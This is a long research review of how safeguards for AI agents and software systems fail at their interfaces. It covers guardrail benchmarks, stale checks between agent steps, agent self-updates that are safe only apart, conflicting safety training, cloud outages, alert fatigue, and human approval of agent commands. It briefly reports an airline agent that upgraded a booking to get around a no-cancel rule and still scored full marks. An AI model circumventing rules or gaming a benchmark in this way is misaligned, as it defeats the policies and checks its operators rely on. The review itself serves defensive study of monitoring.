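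The researchers first tested several guardrails on 324 single actions that people had labelled. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, with 79.9% correct. They then built 45 complete tasks, each with a hazard that the user doesn't mention. In one, the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube history, but the browser also holds entries from other sites that the agent should leave alone. Every task can be completed safely, and the agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, could complete the original versions, which lacked the hazards.

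| Outcome of the 45 tasks | Without guardrail | With guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Completed safely | 28 (62.2%) | 28 (62.2%) |
| Completed unsafely | 17 (37.8%) | 15 (33.3%) |
| Stopped after three rejected proposals | none | 2 (4.4%) |

The guardrail turned one unsafe run into a safe one and stopped another unsafe run. It also stopped a run that had been safe without it. With so few tasks, a difference of two unsafe runs could easily be due to chance.

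Much of the difference between the two tests' results comes from the actions they contain. The Gemini guardrail correctly classified every action from ordinary tasks, but only 50% of the 58 actions from tasks with added hazards. People had labelled 31 of those 58 actions as fine to allow, so a guardrail that allowed everything would have scored 53%.

The guardrail received the screen and the proposed action but misjudged them, so this is a detection failure, not an interface failure. Its 79.9% score also doesn't mean it would stop about four in five unsafe actions.

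### Checks that go stale between an agent's steps

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, studied stale checks in agents that call several tools in a row. An agent might read a calendar, find an hour free and book it with the next call. Someone else may take the hour while the language model is processing the calendar and choosing what to do. The same type of fault, in ordinary software, contributed to a large Amazon Web Services outage in October 2025.

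Lilienthal and Hong took 66 multi-step tasks from AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, chat and office jobs. Working by hand, they found that 56 of the tasks include a check that could go stale. They then tried three remedies with GPT-4o:

- *Rewriting the request.* A model rephrases the user's request to encourage a fresh check immediately before the action. The number of tasks with a vulnerable plan fell from 55 to 53.
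- *Detecting risky pairs.* A model reads the tool descriptions and lists pairs in which one tool checks something that the other relies on. A monitor halts the agent when it is about to complete such a pair. It detected 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's reference solutions, and 14% of those that the agent planned itself.
- *Fusing tools.* The software joins a risky pair into one tool, so that no language model has to run between the check and the action. In the chat tasks this cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

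With all three in place, the share of executed runs containing a vulnerable sequence fell from 12% to 8%, or from about eight runs to about five on 66 tasks. Lilienthal and Hong don't explain why the starting figure is only 12% when 55 of the 66 plans were vulnerable.

The detector was the weakest component. It used only the tool descriptions, while the two researchers had also considered what the user wanted and what the agent planned to do. The fusing step relies on the detector's list of pairs, so it doesn't shorten the gap for pairs missing from that list. In the cases it covered, fusing shortened the gap by 95%. If other people's changes arrive at random, the chance that one falls inside the gap drops by about as much, but not to zero.

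Lilienthal and Hong counted sequences that could go wrong. In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do when the data does change. They ran ten open-source web-browsing agents on nine purpose-built pages and five real websites. In one case, the user wants a ticket if it costs no more than $600. The page shows $500 when the agent reads it and $700 by the time the agent clicks "buy".

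All ten agents failed on at least one of three types of change: buttons that moved or were covered, values that changed, and codes that expired. Agents that choose a button through the page's underlying code often coped with the first type, because their click either reached the right button or did nothing, but agents that click at a position on the screen did not. Neither approach helped with the ticket, because the agent clicks the correct button and only the price has changed.

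Jiang and colleagues propose a gate that records changes to the page while the agent's model is working. If it has recorded any immediately before the click, it cancels the action and alerts the user. This shortens the time in which the page can change undetected from several seconds to roughly a tenth of a second. On a page where advertisements keep reloading, the gate could cancel many harmless actions and alert the user repeatedly. It also can't help an agent that is too slow to enter a code before the code expires.

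Closing the gap completely requires support from the system that holds the data, which can make the check part of the commit. Jiang and colleagues explain that operating systems have long offered such combined operations for files, while a browser gives an outside program no way to freeze a page. A ticket seller could do the same by accepting orders with a maximum price, and a retailer's payment database could, in a single step, confirm that nobody has refunded an order and pay the refund.

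### Updates that are safe only apart

Safe steps can combine badly because of their timing. Spera's theorem describes a different case, in which sets of abilities are safe separately but unsafe together. In *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar effect in running agents by combining an agent's memory, prompts, skills (saved procedures) and tools. None of these was a monitor or a gate, so the results are only indirect evidence about safeguards.

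Some agents update these parts themselves as they gain experience. In Zhang and colleagues' illustration, one update to the prompt adds Bob to a group that may use the company's bank accounts, and one update to memory adds a new account. Bob needs both the permission and the account, so neither update alone gives him access. Together they let him use the new account, although nobody decided that he should.

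For each pair of updates, Zhang and colleagues ran the same request in four configurations: with neither update, with each one alone, and with both. They kept a pair only if the first three runs were safe and each update on its own still let the agent do its job. They counted a failure only if the fourth run was unsafe and the agent's actions showed that the combination caused it. The last condition matters because language models can behave differently when the same run is repeated.

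| Benchmark | Eligible pairs | Failures without monitoring | Failures left by the run-time monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 157 | 22 (14.0%) | 2 (1.3%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 (18.2%) | 0 |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 (1.5%) | 1 (0.1%) |

Some failures appeared only when three updates were combined, so testing every pair would have missed them. In 15 of 138 eligible triples on AgentDojo and 3 of 578 on Agent Security Bench, each update and each pair was safe, but all three together were not.

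The 14% failure rate can't be generalized, because all the AgentDojo runs used variants of one banking request, to calculate a refund, and every pair included the same new tool. The 22 failures may therefore be a few problems that recur in slightly different settings.

Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. If an agent has ten versions each of its memory entries, its prompts and skills, and its tools, there are 3 × 10² + 10³ = 1,300 ways to combine one version from each of at least two of these groups. One new tool adds another 11 × 11 − 1 = 120.

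The run-time monitor avoids testing every combination in advance. It keeps a list of combinations that have interacted before or that a small language model rates as likely to interact. When the last member of a listed combination becomes active, the monitor checks the agent's next action and can block it before it takes effect, so it also works as a gate. It checked 20% to 34% of actions and added 20 to 33 seconds per task, compared with 81 to 140 seconds for checking every action.

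The failure counts were low, but they would probably be higher in real use. The monitor judged actions by the same safety criterion that Zhang and colleagues used to score the results, whereas a company would have to write its own without knowing which harms to expect. A combination missing from the list would also go unchecked.

### Defences that weaken each other

Developers can also build protection into the model itself through further training, but a later round of training can undo the protection from an earlier one. This shows what can happen when each safeguard has to pass only its own test, although these defences are not monitors or gates.

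In *Defenses at Odds*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested six training methods, two each for reducing harmful answers, leaks of private data and stereotypes. They applied two methods aimed at different risks, one after the other, to six fairly small open models, for a total of 144 ordered combinations. In 57 of these, the second method reduced its target risk, but the risk that the first had reduced rose again.

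The size of the effect varied widely. In the published figures, the second defence undid at least a tenth of the first one's gain in 31 of the 57 cases, and at least half in 10. Many of the other effects are small, and with only one training run per combination, chance could account for some of them. But a method that trains models to resist harmful requests weakened earlier training against stereotypes in all twelve cases.

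The order of the defences mattered too. On the smaller Llama model, a privacy method undid 31% of the gain from earlier safety training, but when the same safety training came second, it slightly improved privacy. The results also depended on the model. In one safety-then-privacy sequence, the privacy step undid 70% of the safety gain on the smaller Gemma model but increased it on the larger one. A developer therefore can't rely on a result from another model or another order, and has to repeat the first defence's tests after adding the second.

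Meng, Chen and colleagues also tested a remedy that penalises the second round of training when it pushes the model's internal activity against changes that support the first defence. On six conflicts, the remedy eliminated the loss of the first defence's protection and kept about 97% or more of the second defence's benefit. They chose the six from the cases they had used to work out the cause, so the remedy may work less well on other conflicts.

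A defence against one risk can also affect others. *One Risk Down, Another Up* (Meng, Cong and colleagues, 2025) examined 32 models with added defences, 14 of them released by the defences' original developers. In 77.1% of 166 comparisons, the defence significantly changed a risk it didn't target, usually for the worse. Simple tests could miss the damage. For example, a model might look safer when asked direct questions but reveal more private data under a more demanding test.

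Safety training may also affect outside monitors. If a company sets a monitor's alarm threshold using the errors of one version of a model, further safety training could change which errors the next version makes. The threshold would then be based on errors the model no longer makes, even though the training team and the monitoring team had each passed their own tests.

### What laboratory tests can establish

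Controlled experiments are a good way to show that a failure can happen and what causes it. Few companies could run a customer's request four times with different safeguards, as Zhang and colleagues did with updates, or determine exactly which 800 characters a checking model saw.

These experiments are a much less reliable guide to how often failures happen in use, because researchers choose the tasks. Im's 11.1% is an average of 19.3% at the airline and 0.8% in the shop. A company using the same agent could see a rate near 0.8% if its customers rarely ask for forbidden changes. Small samples add to the uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues' monitor left no failures among 11 pairs on one benchmark, but if those pairs were independent, a true failure rate of 24% would still produce that result one time in twenty.

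Benchmark scores can also miss rule violations. *Soteria* (2026) describes an airline run that received full marks from tau2-bench because the agent cancelled the right bookings. The agent had first upgraded one of them to business class to get around a rule against cancelling it, and it never checked whether the customer had already flown. Across 50 tasks without safeguards, the researchers counted 29 violations of their own version of the rules. Such counts depend on how people interpret the policy. Even after meeting to clarify what policy compliance meant, Im and the second labeller agreed on it in only 74% of conversations.

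Researchers also tend to test their safeguards separately. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviewed 39 papers on protecting the computers that agents use. Five proposed ways to isolate an agent from the rest of the system, and six proposed ways to restrict its permissions. None of the eleven tested its method against one from the other group on a shared benchmark, so these papers don't show whether the two kinds of protection work better together.

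No one seems to have run the most relevant experiment yet. Researchers could take a monitor from one supplier and a gate from another and run the same tasks with neither, with each alone and with both. They could then vary a single assumption, such as the scale of the risk score or how long the gate waits, and count the harmful actions that get through. This would measure interface failures directly, but it would not show how long a mismatch goes unnoticed in a working company or how analysts respond to an alert after handling many others in the same shift.

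## Studies of failures between software systems in use

Records of failures in working software, kept by companies and open-source projects, can show things that laboratory tests can't, such as how long a mismatch lay hidden before it did harm. *Fail through the Cracks* (Tang, Bhandari and colleagues, 2023) was the first in-depth study of failures where the fault lay between systems. The paper's term for these is cross-system interaction failures, and its definition closely matches that of an interface failure.

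They exclude cases in which one system goes down and the other can't handle the outage, which they call dependency failures. In testing, engineers can cause a dependency failure by switching a service off, but to cause an interaction failure they have to keep both systems running and get them to exchange something that one of them misreads.

Most of the systems in the study are for processing or storing data, and few are safeguards. The results are therefore evidence about interfaces in general, although some cases involve a monitor or a gate.

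### How the researchers found the cases

Tang and colleagues first examined public reports of cloud incidents. They took 20 recent incidents each from Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, and all 15 for which Amazon Web Services had published a summary. They judged 11 of the 55 incidents (20%) to be interaction failures. These lasted between 10 minutes and 19 hours, with a median of 106 minutes, and eight also disrupted other services that depended on the failed one.

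The 20% figure (11 of 55 incidents) is rough, because even if the incidents were a random sample, the true share could be from about 12% to 32%. Cloud companies also tend to write up only their worst incidents, so the figure is weak evidence about everyday faults. The reports gave few technical details, and only four of the 11 mentioned a code fix to the interaction that had failed.

For more detail, the researchers searched the public bug trackers of seven open-source systems that companies often run together. They looked for reports whose title or summary named at least two of the systems. They kept those that developers had resolved and rated as major or worse, and that came from real use rather than testing. From the remaining 1,428 reports, they drew 360 at random. Two team members labelled each one independently, and a senior member joined the discussion when they disagreed.

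The sample contained 120 interaction failures and 26 dependency failures. The rest were not cross-system problems. The search had already picked out reports that named two systems, so the proportion of interaction failures in the sample, a third, can't be applied to all serious bugs. The 37% that the study's introduction gives for open-source software needs the same caution, because it matches 39 of 105 reports in an older collection that the compilers had already marked as possibly involving several systems.

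### What the systems disagreed about

The examples below involve five of the seven systems. Spark and Flink process large amounts of data, HDFS stores files across many machines, Hive organises stored data into tables, and YARN allocates computing capacity.

| Where the discrepancy lay | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data exchange | 61 (51%) | HDFS gives compressed files a size of −1, and Spark rejects any file with a negative size |
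| Configuration and monitoring | 39 (32%) | Spark ignores the login settings for its connection to Hive |
| Control logic | 20 (17%) | Flink repeats a request for capacity before YARN has had time to meet it |

Schema problems caused 32 of the 61 data failures. In 14 of these, the systems used different data structures, and in 18 they used different types or meanings for the same value, as the retailer's two teams did with the score of 0.91. Tables accounted for 35 of the 61 failures, and simple name-value pairs for none. That suggests keeping messages between a monitor and a gate simple, though the counts aren't adjusted for how often the systems exchanged each kind of data.

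The Flink case is a timing conflict. Flink requested a number of containers, which are slices of a machine's capacity, from YARN and repeated the request every 500 milliseconds for any it still needed. Its developers assumed YARN would finish each request within that time. When Flink needed many containers, YARN took longer, so Flink requested all the outstanding containers and then the original number again. The requests grew into the thousands and overloaded YARN. A gate that waits 2 seconds for a monitor that may take 5 has the same problem, except that the gate lets an action through instead of overloading the monitor.

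Of the 39 failures in configuration and monitoring, 30 concerned configuration. In 18 of those, one system silently ignored or overwrote a setting meant to control how it interacted with the other. The Red Hat server that ignored longer webhook timeouts had a similar fault.

The other nine cases involved monitoring and are the most similar to a faulty safeguard. In one, Spark reported success for jobs that had failed under YARN, so a monitor that relied on Spark's status would have missed the failures. In another, YARN's memory monitor killed Flink's coordinating process because Flink had not adjusted its memory settings to fit YARN's limit. Nine cases are too few to show which kind of monitoring mismatch is most common.

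### The Google User-ID outage

One of the 11 cloud incidents brought down Gmail, YouTube and many other Google services on December 14, 2020, for 47 minutes according to SecurityWeek's *Google Issues Post Mortem on Gmail, YouTube Outage*. It began in the User ID Service, which keeps a unique identifier for every Google account and handles login credentials. SiliconANGLE's *Google blames last week's outage on Google User ID Service error* (2020) quotes Google's incident report at length, and GitLab's *2020-12-14 Google services are intermittently available* (2020) adds a timeline from a company that rents Google's servers. Together they give this sequence, with times in UTC:

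1. In October, Google registered the User ID Service with a new system for managing storage quotas. Parts of the old system stayed in place and reported the service's usage as 0.
2. A grace period delayed any enforcement, so nothing happened for several weeks.
3. The grace period ran out, and at 11:43 on December 14 the automated system cut the quota of the account database. The server that coordinates updates to the database could no longer write to it.
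4. Most of the data that the service read soon became outdated. For security reasons the service rejects requests when it detects outdated data, so it could no longer verify that users had logged in.
5. By 12:08, engineers had found the cause. They switched off quota enforcement in one data centre at 12:22 and in all of them at 12:27, and most services recovered by 12:31.

The mismatch therefore went unnoticed for at least six weeks and then, in Google's words, "was immediately clear as the new quotas took effect." Google had safety checks against unintended quota changes, but they didn't cover a reported load of zero for a single service. Comparing the zero with the service's recent traffic might have caught the mistake.

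Tang and colleagues classify the outage as an interaction failure because a monitor that Google had deregistered sent a zero, which the quota system treated as the service's expected load. Google's statement that leftover parts of the old system "incorrectly reported" the usage suggests instead that the monitor was faulty. Which classification is right depends on what the old system was supposed to send for a service it no longer tracked, and neither account specifies this. Separate values for "no usage" and "no measurement" would have helped in either case. OpenAI's Guardrails library has the same weakness when it returns "not triggered" for a check that never ran.

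The login service failed closed by rejecting outdated data. That is a sensible default, but here it turned a shortage of database space into a worldwide outage. The failure also took away tools that responders needed. Nearly all customers' workloads could no longer send measurements to Google's monitoring service, and GitLab couldn't open a support ticket because the ticket system required a working Google login.

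In *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (2024), Google engineers Falzone and Treynor Sloss describe an outage very much like this one. A program that trims unused quotas received a usage figure that was far too low for a critical service and calculated a much smaller quota. The software delayed the cut for several weeks so that somebody could step in if it was wrong, but it sent no notice that the cut was pending. Nobody stepped in, and the service eventually lost capacity that it was using. They date the incident to 2021 and don't name the service, so it is unclear whether this was the same outage or a second one.

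### Old and new versions of the same software

An upgrade also creates an interface between the old and new versions of a system, even if one team wrote both. The new version has to read files that the old version saved, and if engineers upgrade a group of machines one at a time, the two versions exchange messages until they finish. The developers of the old version could not know what the new one would require.

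Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Detecting Software Upgrade Failures in Distributed Systems*, examined 123 failures from eight open-source systems, all of which occur only during upgrades. In 63% of them, the two versions made incompatible assumptions about data. About two-thirds of these conflicts were about the data's format and a third about its meaning.

In one case, HDFS identified storage types by their position in a list. Developers added a new type in the middle, which moved every later type down by one. Each version would have worked on its own, but the same number now referred to different types on upgraded machines and on machines still running the old version.

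In another HDFS case, a program writing to a storage machine waited 30 seconds after the machine announced a restart. That was enough for an ordinary restart but usually not for an upgrade. If the machine took longer, the program marked it as bad. If no other machine was available, new data had too few copies and could be lost.

Upgrade failures tend to be severe. Of the 123 failures, 67% affected all or most users, compared with 24% in an earlier study of failures of all kinds. Testing also often misses them. Of the 112 reports with usable version information, 70 came after the new version's release. But upgrade failures are a small part of all failures. Only seven of 198 failures that other researchers drew at random from similar systems involved upgrades. Zhang and colleagues had to search for the word "upgrade" to find enough cases, so they probably missed reports that used other words.

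### Why spare copies don't help

All seven systems in the cross-system study have protections against breakdowns, such as keeping several copies of data or restarting crashed programs. Tang and colleagues found no such protection for the interactions between systems, so they call these interactions single points of failure, meaning that one failed interaction can stop the whole even when every component has a duplicate. For example, if a Spark server rejects a file because its size is −1, a spare Spark server will reject it too.

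The upgrade study includes real examples of this. In five cases, an incompatibility crashed the main server of a group. The software automatically handed over to the standby, as designed, and the standby immediately crashed for the same reason.

This is the case in the earlier backup calculation where every miss has a shared cause. A second copy of the retailer's gate that reads 0.91 as a percentage would release exactly the same refunds as the first. A backup would have to get its information in a different way. Tang and colleagues suggest something similar for data systems, which often offer several ways to reach the same data. A program could try another way when one fails, though they didn't build or test this.

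### Failures that nobody reported

Of the 120 open-source cases, 89 ended in a crash, a hang or a failed job. Only 3 of the 61 data failures produced wrong results. Tang and colleagues warn that this may be partly because users are more likely to report a crash than a silent error. They also left out problems rated as minor, and companies rarely tell a project's developers about their own mistakes, such as planning for too little capacity.

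This bias is serious for anyone applying the study to safeguards. A gate that misreads a risk score wrongly approves refunds instead of crashing. Because approving refunds is also its normal behavior, nobody files a bug report.

Microsoft's incident records give some idea of how much monitors miss. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used records from June 2020 to February 2024 to compare incidents in the company's generative-AI services, such as Azure OpenAI, with incidents in its other cloud services.

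| | Generative-AI services | Other services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people reported instead of monitors | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among incidents that monitors reported | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Different monitors per 100 incidents that monitors reported | 25.9 | 74.4 |

The monitors of the AI services missed more and raised more false alarms. They would have to measure something else, because changing their thresholds would reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other.

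Chen and colleagues point out that many of these monitors were adapted from ones designed for other kinds of service. One of their examples raises an incident if more than 4% of calls fail within an hour. This monitor doesn't count a gibberish answer to a simple question as a failure, because the call itself succeeded. Invalid output was the main symptom in 14.5% of the severe AI incidents, and users often reported it. If a team relies on a failure-rate monitor to catch bad answers, that is an interface failure, because the monitor works as specified. The study doesn't separate such cases from ordinary detection failures. It also found that 45.9% of the AI services were still in development or preview, so some of the monitoring gap may close as they mature.

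In 3.8% of the severe incidents, the main symptom was a malfunction in the content filters that check users' prompts and the model's answers. Some filters let harmful material through, and others blocked legitimate requests.

Incidents that monitors miss can be harder to assign to the right team, even when somebody reports them. Engineers passed 14.3% of the human-reported AI incidents to another team, compared with 9.3% of those that monitors reported. A monitor's ticket usually names the affected service and often links to instructions for dealing with the fault, while a customer may know only that the answers have become strange. The 38.3% figure excludes incidents that neither a monitor nor a person noticed.

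### Newer counts

Nobody seems to have repeated the count of 11 in 55 on newer incidents, but other studies have measured related failures. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier study by Liu and colleagues of 112 severe incidents at Azure, of which 21% came from incompatible assumptions about data formats. In *Incidents During Microservice Decomposition*, Eldenk and Çetin (2025) reviewed 107 incidents between 2020 and early 2025 at their employer, the American clinic operator Carbon Health. In 17 of them, a change accidentally broke compatibility between the company's services and its web or mobile apps.

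| Study | Incidents | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | 55 public reports from three cloud companies | Interaction failures of any kind | 20% |
| Liu and colleagues | 112 severe incidents at Azure | Incompatible data formats | 21% |
| Eldenk and Çetin | 107 incidents at one health company | Changes that broke compatibility | 16% |
| Chen and colleagues | Severe generative-AI incidents at Microsoft | Code bugs across several services | 6.3% |

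The last figure looks much lower mainly because of its definition. Chen and colleagues counted a bug as cross-system if engineers had to change several services to fix it. In the open-source study, developers fixed all but one of the failures by changing only the system that had made the request, so hardly any would have met this definition. Another 6.4% of incidents in Microsoft's count are in a separate category for configuration updates, such as changes that made one component incompatible with others.

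The Carbon Health figures are small, but they cover several years at one company. Most kinds of incident became rarer as its engineers gained experience. Database incidents, for example, fell from 14 in 2021 to none in 2024. Breaking changes stayed at three or four a year, even though the number of developers fell from about 100 in 2022 to 30 by 2025. Eldenk and Çetin noticed that separate teams encountered the same faults with new technology at different times, because each worked largely on its own. Incident reports became less detailed after 2024, which makes the latest numbers less reliable.

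*CloudIR-Bench* (2026) contains 950 public incident reports from Atlassian, GitHub, Azure and two Google services, most of them with a stated cause. It was built to test automatic diagnosis and gives no figure for interaction failures, but researchers could get a better estimate by applying the 2023 definition to the whole set. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey of the literature, lists only 11 empirical studies of failures, compared with 351 on detecting anomalies and finding their causes.

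### Fixes and tests

Developers had merged a fix for 115 of the 120 open-source failures. Of these fixes, 46 (40%) only added a check or better error handling, without changing how the systems interacted. For the compressed files, Spark's developers changed the minimum acceptable file size from 0 to −1. That solved the problem for Spark, but any other program that reads the same files can still have it.

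Such a fix is quick, and developers sometimes address the cause later. In the Flink case, they added a setting in May 2019 that let users lengthen the 500-millisecond interval. In November they rewrote the code so that Flink no longer depended on getting an answer within that time. Developers usually fix the system that makes the request, because changing the system that answers could break other programs that depend on it.

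Tests that run two systems together could find mismatches earlier, but they are rare. Tang and colleagues checked all of Spark's integration tests, which check whether parts work together, and found that only 6% involved another system. Those tests also used one version of the other system, which might not be the version a company runs.

To see what such tests could find, the researchers wrote data through one interface of Spark or Hive and read it back through another. They used 422 values, about half of them deliberately invalid, and applied three simple rules:

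- Valid data should come back unchanged.
- The systems should reject invalid data, or correct it and leave a message.
- Every interface and storage format should give the same result.

The tests exposed 15 discrepancies in recent versions, even though developers had already fixed many problems between the two systems. In one case, a decimal number with too many digits caused an error through one Spark interface, while another interface silently replaced the number with an empty value. Tests like these can catch silent failures that users might never report.

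The developers acknowledged nine of the discrepancies but confirmed only two as bugs. Eight depended on settings that users could change, but a company would need to know which setting to look for, and Spark's query component alone has more than 350. The experiment covered only one pair of systems and didn't measure how many real failures such tests would prevent.

A company could apply the same idea to a safeguard without much work. The retailer could have the vendor's monitor send a score of 0.91 for a dummy refund and see whether the gate holds it, then repeat the test with the monitor switched off. The test would have to use the versions and settings the retailer runs in practice.

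Testing for upgrade failures requires fairly few resources. Zhang and colleagues found that three machines were enough to reproduce any of the failures they studied, that nearly 90% didn't depend on special timing, and that testing each version against the next would expose more than 80%. They built a tool that runs a system's existing tests during an upgrade, and it found 20 previously unknown failures in four systems. A second tool compares how different versions define their data, without running the software. It found more than 800 incompatibilities in seven systems, and developers confirmed close to 300.

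Having upgrade tests is not enough, however. Four of the eight systems already had some, but just as many of their failures escaped into released software. Cassandra, one of the four, had the worst record, with almost 80% of its failures found after release. Its upgrade tests used specially written workloads and none of its much larger collection of ordinary tests. Tools for comparing data definitions also existed, but the developers of these systems weren't using them.

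The problem persists. *UpFuzz* (Han, P C and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer tool that looks for incompatible data formats during storage system upgrades. Six of the bugs the tool found crash the whole group of machines, and four lose or corrupt data. *Cross-System Interaction Failures* (Xu and Sun, 2024) describes the techniques needed for cross-system failures more broadly as "often unavailable or under-developed".

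Google's engineers have looked for mismatches in the design instead, by applying STPA, Leveson's method of asking how each command could become unsafe, to some of the company's most complex systems. They found that if the usage figure were too low, the program that trims quotas would work as designed and take away capacity that the service needed. Until then, engineers had paid much more attention to how the program calculated quotas than to where its usage figures came from.

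Falzone and Treynor Sloss write that these analyses each took some weeks of engineers' time and together uncovered hundreds of scenarios that could have led to harm, which Google then addressed. They don't compare STPA with another kind of review or estimate how many of the scenarios would have caused an outage. Careful engineers given the same amount of time might have found many of the same scenarios by other means.

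## Studies of the people who handle alerts and monitoring

A test that connects a monitor to a gate can show that an alert arrives, but not what the recipient will do. Researchers have studied how people respond to alerts in security teams and clinics, and more recently among programmers who approve AI agents' actions.

### Analysts at two false-alarm rates

In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, Layman and Roden (2023) asked 52 volunteers from a university's computing community to act as junior security analysts. Each alarm concerned "impossible travel", such as one account logging in from Seattle and Moscow less than two hours apart. An alarm could be false if, for example, the user had connected through a private network that disguised their location. The volunteers had a guide for telling real alarms from false ones, and decided whether to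 escalate each alarm to a senior analyst.

One group judged 50 alarms, of which 25 were real and 25 were false. The other group also judged 50, but 43 of them (86%) were false, which is closer to what working systems produce. The researchers didn't tell either group how many alarms were false or whether their answers were right. They excluded one person who failed an attention check.

| Median result | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
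|---|---|---|
| Real alarms that the volunteer escalated | 83% | 86% |
| Escalated alarms that were real | 80% | 33% |
| Time for the whole task | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

Only the differences in the last two rows are statistically significant. Layman and Roden conclude that a 50% false-alarm rate would make analysts much more accurate. But most of the drop from 80% to 33% in the share of escalations that were real would occur even if analysts' judgement stayed the same, because the second group had a larger share of false alarms. An analyst who always escalates 80% of real alarms and 25% of false ones would be right in 76% of escalations in the first group and 34% in the second. Overall, the two groups classified an average of 75% and 76% of alarms correctly.

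The extra false alarms slowed people down and would have given the senior analysts more to sort through. People may have taken more care because the system was unreliable, or false alarms may just take longer to judge. The researchers didn't compare the time spent on false and real alarms.

The experiment also can't rule out that false alarms make people miss more attacks. On average, the second group escalated 69% of real alarms and the first 78%. That gap could be chance, because each person in the second group had only seven real alarms, but it would matter if it were real. The alarms were realistic, since Roden and Layman (2020) had derived them from the university's own detection systems in *Cry Wolf*. The working conditions were less realistic, because the session lasted under an hour and a missed attack harmed nobody.

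Layman and Roden review earlier experiments that suggest how people adapt to alarms over time. Participants who were told that an alarm was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time responded to roughly that share of alarms. When they couldn't check the alarms, they tended to respond to all of them or none.

False alarms may do more damage than misses. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007), in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 students do a tracking task while an imperfect automatic aid helped them watch a system for faults. An aid prone to false alarms hurt their overall performance more than one prone to misses. False alarms made the students less ready to respond to an alarm and less ready to trust the aid when it was silent, while misses seemed to reduce only that trust. This was one small laboratory study, and it doesn't settle where to set a monitor's threshold. A retailer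 still has to weigh losses from missed fraud against the analyst's time and trust.

### Why a good monitor can produce mostly false alerts

Suppose 1 refund in 1,000 is fraudulent. The monitor catches 99% of the frauds and wrongly flags 1% of honest refunds. Out of 100,000 refunds:

- 100 are fraudulent, and the monitor flags 99 of them;
- 99,900 are honest, and the monitor flags 999 of them.

The analyst therefore gets 1,098 alerts, of which 99, or about 9%, are real. Catching every fraud would barely change this, because 100 out of 1,099 is still about 9%. Cutting the share of honest refunds that the monitor flags from 1% to 0.1% would raise the figure to about 50%. Stefan Axelsson argued in 2000 that when attacks are rare, an intrusion detector likewise needs an extremely low rate of false alarms to be useful.

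The term "false alarm rate" itself causes interface failures because it has two meanings. It can mean the share of harmless events that trigger an alert (in this example, 1% of honest refunds) or the share of alerts that are false (in this example, 91%). Layman and Roden use the second meaning, while Anthropic uses the first for Claude Code's automatic checks. If the vendor promises 1% in the first sense and the retailer reads it in the second, the retailer will expect about 100 alerts and get nearly 1,100. At five minutes each, that is 92 hours of work instead of 8.

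### Reminders that clinicians override

Clinics have better records of how people actually respond to alerts than most security teams do, because their software logs each alert and what the clinician did with it. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of health centres in and around New York City. In earlier studies, clinicians had overridden between 49% and 96% of alerts.

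A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and accepted 19% of them. The same clinician received nearly 1,000 warnings a year about drug interactions and allergies. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of these.

Ancker and colleagues compared two explanations that often share the name "alert fatigue". The first is overload, in which people get too much information to pick out what matters. The second is desensitisation, in which they respond less to an alert the longer they have been seeing it. They found:

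- *More reminders per visit.* With each additional reminder, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one.
- *More repeats.* About a quarter of reminders repeated one that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. For every five percentage points added to this share, acceptance fell by 10%.
- *More patients.* Clinicians with more patients or more visits were no less likely to accept reminders.
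- *More time.* Of six newly introduced reminders, only one showed an early peak in acceptance followed by a drop. It was for flu vaccination, and later in the season many patients had probably had the vaccine elsewhere.

These results fit overload from uninformative alerts better than desensitisation. But the sample was only six reminders, and Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

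A high override rate doesn't prove carelessness. After overriding a reminder once, clinicians overrode 88% of its repeats for the same patient. That could be fatigue, but a good reason for declining a vaccine in March is often still a good reason in May. Nobody reviewed which overrides were correct, because there were more than a million alerts, so the records don't show how often clinicians should have followed a reminder.

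### People who approve an AI agent's actions

Before Anthropic made automatic review the default for most subscribers in August 2026, Claude Code usually asked its user for permission before running a command, so the user was part of the mechanism that allowed or blocked commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Both sources promote auto mode, the automatic reviewer that replaces these requests.

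The approval rate by itself is weak evidence of inattention. If 97% of commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of all commands. Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they don't approve everything automatically. But users may reject a plan because of taste, while they seldom have reason to reject a harmless command.

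In a more informative experiment by Anthropic, a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured.

| Result for the same 1,053 commands | Commands |
|---|---|
| Both the tester and auto mode blocked it | 137 |
| Only auto mode blocked it | 800 |
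| Only the tester blocked it | 6 |
| Neither blocked it | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and auto mode caught 89%. Using both would have raised the number caught only from 937 to 943, so human approval added almost nothing as a backup in this setting.

The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The drop looks like fatigue, but it could also arise because people who approve without reading reach their fiftieth request sooner. More importantly, the testers were not working on their own code. Programmers might read more carefully when a command could delete their own work, so the 13.6% may be too low for real projects.

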